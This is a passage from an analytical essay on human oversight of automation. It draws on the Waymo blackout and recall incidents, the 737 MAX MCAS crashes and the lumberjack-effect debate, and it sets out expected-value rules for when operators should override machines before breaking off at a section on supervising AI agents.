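To keep up, the company would need about 117 agents, of whom 92 would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could also change the software. If the cars in the blackout needed help half as often, requests would fall to 133 a minute and the queue would almost disappear. Waymo chose to change its software, giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. That reduces the load in the next blackout, but not in an emergency where the cars need help with something else. Waymo also told Markey that requests per mile are falling and that staffing will change accordingly. If it cuts staff to match demand on quiet days,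 it will have fewer people for the next surge.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests other possible causes, which he labels as speculation. The cars might have rejected everything the agents recommended, or the company might have managed the queue badly. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who deals with each car separately could easily miss that.

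At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. City officials objected that firefighters and police were doing the company's recovery work. A company that removes the driver still needs people who can reach a stranded car, and the city had been providing some of them.

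### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, which pushed the nose down in the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, was also an automatic protection. It relied on only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The Lion Air crew trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, and MCAS kept trimming it down. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual, so they did not know what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after Boeing had issued a warning, cut the power to the trim motor as the checklist required. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

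Another crew met the same problem and landed safely. But Kahn and colleagues cite an NTSB finding that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another, and not in the way Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard. Boeing's philosophy called for designs based on pilots' past training and experience. Kahn and colleagues suggest Boeing may have broken this principle by failing to explain the new system.

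Supporters of automatic protection can fairly reply that Boeing did not remove the operator from emergency intervention when it designed MCAS. Boeing automated the protection but relied on the crew to disable it if it went wrong, and supporters want to end that kind of reliance. But any protection can act on false data, and then something else has to stop it. If that is another machine, it needs independent information. Extra sensors of the same type do not provide this if they fail together, as the probes on Air France 447 did.

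Airbus's hard limits have the same weakness. In 2008, false angle-of-attack data led the computers of a Qantas A330 to push the nose down twice in cruise, injuring more than 100 people.

Boeing's redesign gave the crew more authority. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It normally acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. This reduces the aircraft's automatic protection, but a false reading can no longer set off the repeated movements that overwhelmed the two crews.

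### When the safe state is not safe

A fallback works in the situations its designers expected. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was expanding across 15 US cities and that its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for. Floods are one example. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). After it updated the software, another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, cars in San Francisco stopped in flooded streets and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service there.

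The same month, California banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a moving police roadblock. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

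These incidents do not negate the company's crash record, but they show that replacing thousands of drivers with one program makes errors less independent. If the software misreads a police signal, every car running it may make the same mistake, whereas a human driver's misreading is limited to one car. A correction can also reach the whole fleet, which is an advantage, but only after somebody discovers the error.

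Stopping can also create a hazard. Smith, a law professor, wants the engineering standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as reaching a safe condition. The standard distinguishes "level 3" systems, which rely on a person to take over when asked, from "level 4" systems, which must work without one. Smith says a car that waits for advice in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs at level 3. On that view, some of the cars in San Francisco still depended on people to rescue them, and those people were overloaded.

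A passive reactor can remain safe for days and a stopped car perhaps for minutes, but an airliner has to keep flying until it can land on a suitable runway. Some small aircraft can already do this automatically if the pilot is incapacitated, but those systems depend on a working aircraft. The crew of Qantas 32 had to find out how their badly damaged aircraft handled before they could land it, and no designer had written a program for that damage. EASA's researchers could not show that one pilot alone was as safe as two, even in cruise.

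Remote staff also start without context. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. No one was hurt. The NTSB's investigation is still preliminary, and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) does not explain why the agent answered "No".

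The companies assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. That may work when a suggested path would hit a cyclist, because the sensors can detect the cyclist. When the software requests help because it cannot identify something, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, so the safeguard works less well. The company could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. This would lengthen the wait, but the car had already stopped, so waiting longer would usually have been safe.

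An operator who authorises actions can also have only seconds to decide, which is much the same problem as a pilot having seconds to take over. The US Army's Patriot missile system can identify a threat and leave the decision to fire to a person. Kahn and colleagues describe three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, two of which involved misidentified aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved the wrong target. The Army had trained its crews to react fast and trust the system.

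### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators who keep formal control of a machine without the means to exercise it can take the blame when it fails. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the occupants. Investigators, courts and the public hold the nearest person responsible, even if that person had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

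In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her but misidentified her, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had also given her the job of watching a machine that usually worked, which people are known to do badly.

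Blaming the nearest person can also delay repairs. Kahn and colleagues quote the transport researcher David Zipper, who criticises the common American claim that human error alone causes 94% of road crashes. He argues that the claim implies nobody else could have prevented them. If the pilots had received all the blame for the MAX crashes, Boeing would have had less reason to change MCAS.

Removing the operator from emergencies may not solve this problem, because a company can remove the driver and still leave someone to blame. Nobody can fairly blame a person for missing a rescue that the design does not require. But if the Austin car had hit a child, the agent who typed "No" would have been an obvious person to blame, even though Waymo had designed the system so that one answer could send the car past the bus.

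Elish's idea does not excuse every operator, because some are negligent and some have real control. An investigator can tell the cases apart by asking whether a trained person in that post would have had the information, time and authority to prevent the accident. A company can check this before an accident by testing ordinary operators in realistic emergencies without warning them. If most of them fail, the fault lies in the job the company designed, and the company should not rely on the next operator to succeed.

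## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

How much the machine normally does may affect whether ordinary operators pass a realistic test. If every increase in automation makes people worse at handling failures, employers have a good reason to return some of the work to operators. But if good design can prevent this, employers would do better to keep the automation and spend the money on displays and fallbacks.

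### The conundrum and the lumberjack effect

In 2017 Endsley called the pessimistic view the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over. This combines two claims, one about how much the machine does and one about how rarely it fails. Most experiments have tested only the first.

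The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues predict a "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but to worsen performance when it fails, because operators have lost situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a computer that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. If the effect holds, a more automated version would make surgeons faster and more accurate, but its errors would do more damage.

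### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is the 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. To rank the degrees, they divided a task into the stages of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine could flag a symptom, diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment or give the drug through a pump. A machine counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

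The experiments measured very different things, such as the time taken to identify a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported how large their effects were. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment from worst to best, and treated them as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated a correlation between the two rankings, Kendall's tau. A tau of 1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no overall trend. The averages were:

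| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit of more automation in normal operation is well supported, but the drop in performance after a breakdown is less certain. Five of the nine experiments found worse performance with more automation, three found essentially no effect, and one found a slight improvement. Onnasch and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, the p-values would double, and only the benefit in normal operation would be statistically significant.

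The averages are also a poor measure of how much worse operators handle failures as automation increases. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant loss gives a tau of −1, whether operators took one second or one minute longer to respond.

The loss seemed to become steep when the machine moved from analysing the situation to choosing a response. Six experiments compared automation on either side of that line, and their average tau after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues' explanation is close to the one Endsley and Kiris gave in 1995, that people stay more aware when they make the decisions themselves.

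More automation plausibly makes failures harder to handle, but the correlation of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Both tested students and were run by members of Onnasch's team.

Onnasch and colleagues found no medium degree of automation that avoided the penalty. They recommend that operators keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions when their ability to take over matters. This supports giving routine work back to operators and suggests that the work should include decisions.

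In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays reduced the penalty, but they had too few experiments to rule out an effect. Endsley cites several individual experiments in which displays that explained the automation reduced or removed the penalty, and a NASA presentation also states that this kind of transparency can reduce it.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

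Most of the people in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four showed little sign of the lumberjack effect. But only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, so together they mainly show how little researchers had tested professionals.

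*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported a test with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Eight three-person crews each worked through four scenarios with a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a procedure and can carry out some of them. The crews worked manually in one scenario and with one of three increasing degrees of automation in the others. The data appear to come from a 2002 experiment at Halden, which the researchers had not designed to test the lumberjack effect.

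Each scenario began with a routine test of the reactor's pressure relief system that took about half an hour. It involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that each relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The procedure system could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve.

A new disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a cooling pump, then activated the relief system again. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. Each time, the crew had to deal with the valve while handling everything else.

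The degree of automation did not significantly affect response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and this trend accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores (p = 0.01). The researchers measured awareness by asking operators after each scenario how important each of eight readings had been, then comparing their answers with those of experts.

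*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) presents results in which crews reported significantly more trouble with being out of the loop at higher levels of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but their performance did not show this trouble. They may have been compensating for a real difficulty or may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Jamieson and Skraaning are cautious about such ratings, while Wickens and colleagues would give them more weight.

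### What the critics dispute

Wickens and colleagues object that the procedure system kept working when the valve failed. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose the automation they rely on, or when it misleads them. An aid that keeps working might well help a crew manage a fault elsewhere in the plant, and a more automated aid might help more.

Endsley shares most of their objections but not this one, because many real automation failures start in the equipment around the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also seem to have been unsure how to classify the event. In 2018 they listed what appears to be the same result under routine performance, but in 2020 they treated it as performance during a failure and said they had no routine measure. The experiment is best understood as testing automation that visibly stops because something else has broken, and it shows little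 about automation that keeps running and gives wrong advice.

The awareness result has a separate problem. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that crews answered the questions at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that nobody has fully validated any measure of awareness for process control, and that pausing a realistic scenario to ask questions can disrupt the work. These difficulties explain their choice of measure, but do not make it a good guide to what the crews knew when the valve stuck.

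Endsley's statistical objection is weaker. She doubted that awareness had really changed because the confidence intervals for the four degrees of automation overlapped. But the same operators worked under all four conditions, and Skraaning and Jamieson rightly point out that overlapping intervals do not settle the matter in such a design. Suppose three crews score 40, 60 and 80 without automation, and 45, 65 and 85 with it. The two ranges overlap almost completely, yet every crew improved by 5 points.

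The critics have a stronger case about the number of crews. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences between conditions. For an effect of half a standard deviation, which would still matter in a control room, the chance is about 23%. The full analysis used four conditions and may have been somewhat more likely to detect an effect, but a study of eight crews could easily miss a moderate penalty.

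Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power of this analysis at 94%, which makes a large penalty in those scenarios less likely. But power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, so the analysis could still have missed a smaller penalty.

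Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, suggested Bayes factors as a better way to interpret such results. A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that there is too little data to detect one. A Bayes factor helps to separate these possibilities by comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data. If it favours "no effect" by 10 to 1, the data are ten times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative. If it is close to 1, the data provide almost no evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

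Loft proposed applying this to the nuclear experiment and to earlier ones with professionals. Skraaning and Jamieson were wary because the answer depends partly on what researchers assume beforehand, which can be subjective. But researchers who stated their assumptions would at least have to say how large a penalty they expect, which is much of what this dispute is about.

The two sides also disagree about what would count against the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, so for them, failures to find it in realistic settings are serious evidence against it. Endsley says the effect is probabilistic, and that displays, training and competing tasks can all change the odds. Her version is more believable but less useful to a designer, who needs to know whether the effect will appear in a particular control room.

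### Which operators and which failures

Differences in who was operating the system and how it failed explain some of the disagreement. A student who has used a simulated plant for a few hours may know little about it beyond what the aid provides. A licensed operator already knows the plant without the aid, so may lose less when the aid stops.

Even experienced crews can lose awareness of the situation, however. Endsley cites Gawron's review of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, and classes 58% of them as cases in which experienced crews in real aircraft were out of the loop or lacked situation awareness. But the review includes only cases that went wrong, so we can't tell from it how often crews with the same automation handled a failure well, or whether crews with less automation would have done better.

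How operators use the time that automation frees also matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that when drivers using automation turned to other tasks, their situation awareness fell below that of manual drivers. Endsley argues that the nuclear crews had no such competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson strongly disagree, since the crews were handling several problems at once. But those problems were all in the plant, so working on them would have kept the crews' attention there, whereas reading messages takes a driver's attention off the road.

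Surprise is another difference. Endsley notes that the nuclear crews would probably have expected trouble after their first stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning randomised the order of the conditions, which stops practice from systematically favouring one of them, but the fourth stuck valve would still be less surprising than the first. With eight crews and four conditions, only about two crews per condition met the fault for the first time. Loft notes that most laboratory experiments also repeat failures within a session, even though people often miss the first one and then improve. Both sides may therefore be underestimating how much harder automation makes it to handle a failure that comes once in a career.

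Operators also face different demands when a failure is announced than when it is silent. The meta-analysis's main measure of failure covered complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. When the automation stayed on and people followed its wrong advice, Onnasch and colleagues counted that as a loss of situation awareness. The −0.34 figure is therefore weak evidence about silent failures, which operators are most likely to miss.

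Finally, average performance can hide rare catastrophes. If a more automated system makes most crews slightly faster but leads one crew in 50 to do something disastrous, the average may hardly change. Even if none of eight crews makes a catastrophic error, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the conundrum. People with little experience often do worse after a breakdown if the machine had been choosing their actions, but nobody has shown that every increase in automation harms professionals, or that professionals are immune. Until there is better evidence, it is sensible to leave operators some of the decisions when this does little harm to normal operation. A designer who automates those decisions should test how operators perform both when the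 automation stops and when it goes wrong without warning.

### A study that could settle it

Airline pilots would be the best participants, because they are professionals, there are many of them and they already train in simulators. The study should compare two degrees of automation, one on each side of the boundary Onnasch and colleagues identified. In one version, the computer would diagnose a problem and leave the crew to choose the response. In the other, it would also choose and carry out the response. Half the crews in each version would use a conventional display, and half would use one built to Mumaw's list of what a crew should be able to tell about its automation.

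Each crew would fly with working automation long enough to get used to it, while the researchers recorded how well the crew performed. Then, without warning, the computer would act on a false but believable sensor reading. Each crew would face only one such failure, and other instruments would show enough to reveal it. The aircraft would have to be in the same state when the failure began in every group, so that crews with more automation did not start in a worse position. Assessors who did not know which version of the automation a crew had used would judge whether the crew returned the aircraft to safe flight within a fixed time.

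Suppose that with conventional displays, 80% of crews succeed when they choose the response and 60% succeed when the computer does. Researchers would need about 80 crews in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To find out whether the better display removes the penalty, they would have to compare the penalty with one display to the penalty with the other, which takes more crews. If the success rate with the better display is 80% for both degrees of automation, the number needed in each of the four groups is about:

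(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 0.20² ≈ 141

That makes about 565 crews, or 1,130 pilots. Several airlines could recruit that many through regular simulator sessions, but they would need several equivalent versions of the failure because pilots might tell each other about it. A similar study with licensed reactor crews would be much harder to staff, so the nuclear industry would probably have to pool results from many plants that used the same scenarios.

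If crews did worse with both displays when the computer chose the response, the case for returning decisions to operators would be much stronger. If the better display closed the gap, an airline could keep the automation and pay for the display. If the penalty was close to zero with both displays, and the results were precise enough to rule out a meaningful penalty, Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts would hold for pilots too. Even this study could not measure the rarest errors. If none of the 141 crews in a group lost the aircraft, the true rate for that group could still be about 2%.

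## When should a person be able to override the machine?

Whether an airline should let crews overrule the computer depends on how often crews would prevent accidents by doing so, how often they would cause them, and how much harm would result in each case. People who favour human authority cite accidents that crews prevented, and opponents cite accidents that crews caused. A study of how often crews recover when the computer is wrong would answer only part of the question, because crews who can overrule the computer can also do so when it is right.

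### Comparing the errors of people and machines

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a simple way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The designer estimates how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The designer also needs the prior probability of a failure and how much good or harm each right or wrong decision would do. For both the person and the machine, the designer multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the one with the higher total, called the expected value.

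False alarms matter more in the choice between a person and a machine as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 hours. A person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 normal hours. A machine misses 1% of failures but raises a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 normal hours. Over a million hours, the person misses 20 failures and raises about 100 false alarms, while the machine misses one failure and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The machine is the better choice if a missed failure does more harm than about 47 false alarms. If failures were ten times rarer, a missed failure would have to do more harm than about 470 false alarms.

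### A rule for overriding

The same reasoning applies when a machine acts and a person may overrule it. As an illustration, let p be the chance that the machine is wrong on a given occasion, r the chance that an intervention then rescues the system, and L the loss this avoids. Let f be the chance of a harmful intervention when the machine is right, and H the loss this causes. Giving the operator authority to override pays when:

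p × r × L > (1 − p) × f × H

If the machine is wrong once in a million occasions, half of interventions succeed and the two losses are equal, f must be below about one in two million:

(0.000001 × 0.5) / 0.999999 ≈ 0.0000005

This standard is demanding, but f covers every occasion on which the machine is right, and the operator does nothing on nearly all of them. An operator who wrongly intervenes once in 100,000 of these occasions, and does harm in a tenth of those cases, has an f of one in a million, which is twice the limit.

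As machines improve, people may also intervene more often than necessary because they feel they contribute too little. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which people felt this way when the automation was far more capable than they were.

However, p may be higher than designers believe, because their estimate covers only the faults they foresaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that their analysis rests on a false belief of the kind Downer describes, and that if it does, the machine is wrong once in 1,000 occasions. Overall, p then rises to about 11 in a million, and the limit on f rises to about 1 in 180,000. A small doubt about the designers' analysis can therefore considerably strengthen the case for human authority, as long as operators have a reasonable chance of handling the faults the designers missed.

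### Cheap interventions and better evidence

Operators can make many more mistakes and still do more good than harm when a needless intervention does little damage. A crew that abandons a landing unnecessarily usually loses only some fuel and a few minutes. If that does a ten-thousandth as much harm as the accident it might have prevented, f can be as high as 1 in 200. Designers can therefore make human authority safer by giving operators mild, reversible options, such as pausing the machine. But whether an option is mild depends on the setting. A stopped robotaxi is usually just a nuisance, but during the San Francisco power cut some blocked firefighters.

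Changing who is in control also has a cost. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) calculates how inclined a person must be to intervene before an override is worthwhile. In the simplest version of its model, this threshold is the person's switching cost divided by the sum of the person's and the robot's. If the person's cost is 1 and the robot's is 3, the threshold is 25%. Swapping the two costs raises it to 75%. A designer who wants people to step in sooner can make it easier for them to take over.

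Operators may also have evidence that the machine is wrong in a particular case. Suppose an independent instrument contradicts the machine 99% of the time when the machine is wrong, but only once in 10,000 times when it is right. A contradiction then raises the chance that the machine is wrong from one in a million to about 1%. If the losses are equal, overriding is now worthwhile when fewer than about 1 in 200 mistaken interventions would do harm. If a second independent instrument also contradicts it, the chance that the machine is wrong rises to about 99%, and overriding is worthwhile even if every mistaken intervention does harm.

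A person's own judgement adds less if the machine is much better at the task. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime") for how well someone tells real events from noise. At best, the combined score of person and machine is:

√(person's d′² + machine's d′²)

If the person and the machine each score 2, together they can reach 2.8. If the machine scores 4 and the person scores 1, together they can reach only 4.1, so the person adds almost nothing.

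### An alert that operators should obey

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, did this kind of calculation for a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that one of the factory's 30 milk tanks is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. The factory has nearly 3,900 of these alerts a month, and only about one is false, because a faulty sensor indicates that a full tank is empty.

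An operator who doubts an alert can climb a ladder and look into the tank. This takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average. Operators estimated that their memory of whether a tank held milk was right about 90% of the time. But even when the operator believes the tank is full, the chance that the alert is false is only about 0.2%, so obeying it costs about 11 shekels on average, compared with about 748 for checking. Checking would cost less only if the chance of a false alert were above about 13%.

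The operator should therefore always obey the machine. Douer and colleagues measure a person's causal responsibility by how uncertain the person's action is to someone who knows the machine's output. An operator who always obeys has zero responsibility on this measure. The researchers described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk, and asked five people at the factory who was responsible. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the quality manager and chief financial officer largely agreed. The control-room operator they asked thought the operator's responsibility was low.

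Five people are too few to generalise from, and the managers' judgment had some basis. In the case they judged, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts four hours. That is much stronger evidence than an operator's general memory of 30 tanks, and the operator could have learned it by calling the supervisor. A display showing when each tank was last full would have given the operator the same information without a call.

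### Rescues that leave no accident

In aviation, the argument about authority often starts from human error, which NASA's Holbrook and Null say is involved in up to 80% of accidents. They compare this figure with one from a 2013 study of flight-path management by a joint US industry and Federal Aviation Administration group. Observations of airline crews indicated that pilots intervene to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights.

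ALPA's *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), from a pilots' union, combines these figures with worldwide jet data for 2007 to 2016, when there were about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. It calculates that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed:

(629,000 × 0.20) / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

The union has an interest in showing that pilots are valuable, and the figure counts malfunctions that pilots handled, not accidents they prevented. If one in 1,000 of those malfunctions would have caused an accident without a pilot, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one involving human error. If the fraction is one in a million, they prevented about one accident for every six involving human error. The calculation includes no estimate of this fraction, so it cannot show whether pilots should have the final say.

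The 80% figure is also a poor measure of the harm pilots do. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, notes that pilots are involved in every accident because they are aboard trying to fix the problem. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), she says that just over half of accidents include a technical failure that the pilots could not resolve. Investigators may find human error in such an accident even though the machine failed first.

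Accident counts leave out the accidents that operators prevent. Suppose an airline's automation fails dangerously 100 times over several years. Pilots save the aircraft in 95 of those cases, but they also cause 10 accidents by overriding automation that was working. The airline would record 15 accidents, two-thirds of them caused by pilots. If it took away the pilots' authority to override to prevent those 10 accidents, it would have 100, because pilots could no longer step in when the automation failed.

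Rescue stories can mislead in the other direction, because nobody sees what the machine would have done without help. Suppose the automation would have recovered on its own in 90 of the 95 cases. Without overrides, there would have been 10 accidents instead of 15, yet the accident records and the pilots' stories would be the same as before. People are also more likely to retell a dramatic rescue than a needless intervention that did no harm.

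Holbrook argues that design decisions carry a significant, largely unrecognised risk when they neglect what people contribute to safety. He thinks researchers could learn much more about people's contribution from data that already exists or would be easy to collect.

### Responsibility and the time to act

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Pritchett points out that pilots can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for the outcome. They therefore have to monitor the automation closely enough to intervene as fast as it can fail. She objects to this arrangement because people are poor monitors and most automation cannot detect its own limits and alert the pilot.

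In some new aircraft, pilots could not take over even if they were watching closely. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues describe a NASA concept for an aircraft that hovers on several rotors. A person cannot control the rotor speeds directly, so flying manually would not help if the aircraft lost all power while hovering. They argue that automation responsible for a critical decision must make every contribution to safety that a pilot made in that role, including coping with events nobody planned for. They acknowledge that this is currently very difficult.

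Operators can reasonably bear responsibility only if they have time to act. MITRE describes a 1976 analysis by Curry and Gai that divides the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. If the decision counts as a separate step, the operator's time budget is:

detecting + understanding + deciding + acting < time until harm is unavoidable

The time for acting includes any delay before the system responds. Suppose a drone is beyond recovery 20 seconds after its automation fails. Its remote operator needs four seconds to understand the problem, two to decide and two to act, which leaves 12 seconds to detect the failure. If the operator supervises ten drones without alarms and looks at each for six seconds in turn, the operator returns to each drone once a minute. The operator can catch a failure in time only if it happens during a look or in the 12 seconds before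 one. That is 18 seconds of every minute, so r is at most 30%, however skilled the operator is. To catch every failure in time, the operator could supervise at most three drones. Even three would be too many if the response times are averages, because slower operators would respond to some failures too late.

Automation can also use up the time a person has to intervene by hiding a failure as it develops. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a China Airlines 747 that lost its rightmost engine in 1985. The aircraft began to roll right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel left. The pilot was trying to diagnose the problem with his hands off the controls, so he did not notice the wheel turning. He could have taken over at any time, but did so only after the right wing had dropped and the nose had pitched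 down. He regained control at 9,500 feet and landed safely.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores a system's automation from 0 to 1 on how much the machine decides, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures, then takes the highest of the three as the overall score. A system that needs human approval (0.5) and is easy to override (0.1), but whose failures are slow to come to light (0.9), scores 0.9. Using the highest score is sensible for judging responsibility, because approval and an off switch are little use to someone who does not know anything is wrong.

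If ordinary operators cannot respond in the time available, an employer can give them earlier warnings or fewer machines to supervise, or slow the machines down. If none of these works, the employer should not hold operators responsible for preventing the failure.

### Authority that changes during a task

Whether the person or the machine should have authority can change within seconds, because the time available to act can change that quickly. When an engine fails during take-off, the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, V1, and to continue otherwise. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop, and the alert may be false.

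Inagaki modelled the expected losses and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the choice depends on the situation. Inagaki also considered a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". In experiments, shifting authority led to more accurate decisions than improving the displays alone.

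A computer can also act unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. Inagaki describes a simulation of a reactor emergency in which this arrangement had the shortest expected completion time. The operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted first and informed the operator afterwards. A veto gives the operator real authority only if the set time is long enough to understand the proposed action and decide whether to stop it.

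The person and the machine must not work against each other. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, unintentionally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to keep descending. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. The autopilot countered his force on the controls as it would a disturbance, so he pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. An override should therefore make the machine give up control.

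Overriding is also more dangerous when other people depend on what the machine does. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that coordinates instructions between aircraft, so that one climbs while the other descends. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after a pilot followed air traffic control's instruction instead of the system's. A pilot who is certain that the system's instruction is wrong may still disregard it, but needs stronger evidence than usual because the other crew may be following theirs.

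### Data that would settle the question

To settle the question for a sector, researchers would need to estimate each term in the override rule from all operations, not just accidents. To estimate p, companies would have to record every time the machine was wrong, including the times it recovered by itself. To estimate f and H, they would have to record every override and reconstruct what the machine would have done without it. Airlines could start with the data their flight recorders already store, and driverless-car companies could replay events in simulation. Real failures are too rare to give a good estimate of r or the time operators need, so researchers would have to measure both in simulators, without warning the operators that a failure is coming.

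The amount of data needed depends on how small f has to be. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in two million, researchers would need about six million occasions without a harmful intervention. Airlines worldwide make that many flights in a few months, but the nuclear industry is far too small to collect comparable data on emergencies. It would do better to limit the harm from needless interventions and give operators plenty of time. Where failures are frequent and losses are easy to price, a sector may need very little data. The cheese factory needed only its alert records, its operators' estimate of their own memory, and the costs of spoiled milk and lost production.

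## Applying the proposals to people who supervise AI agents

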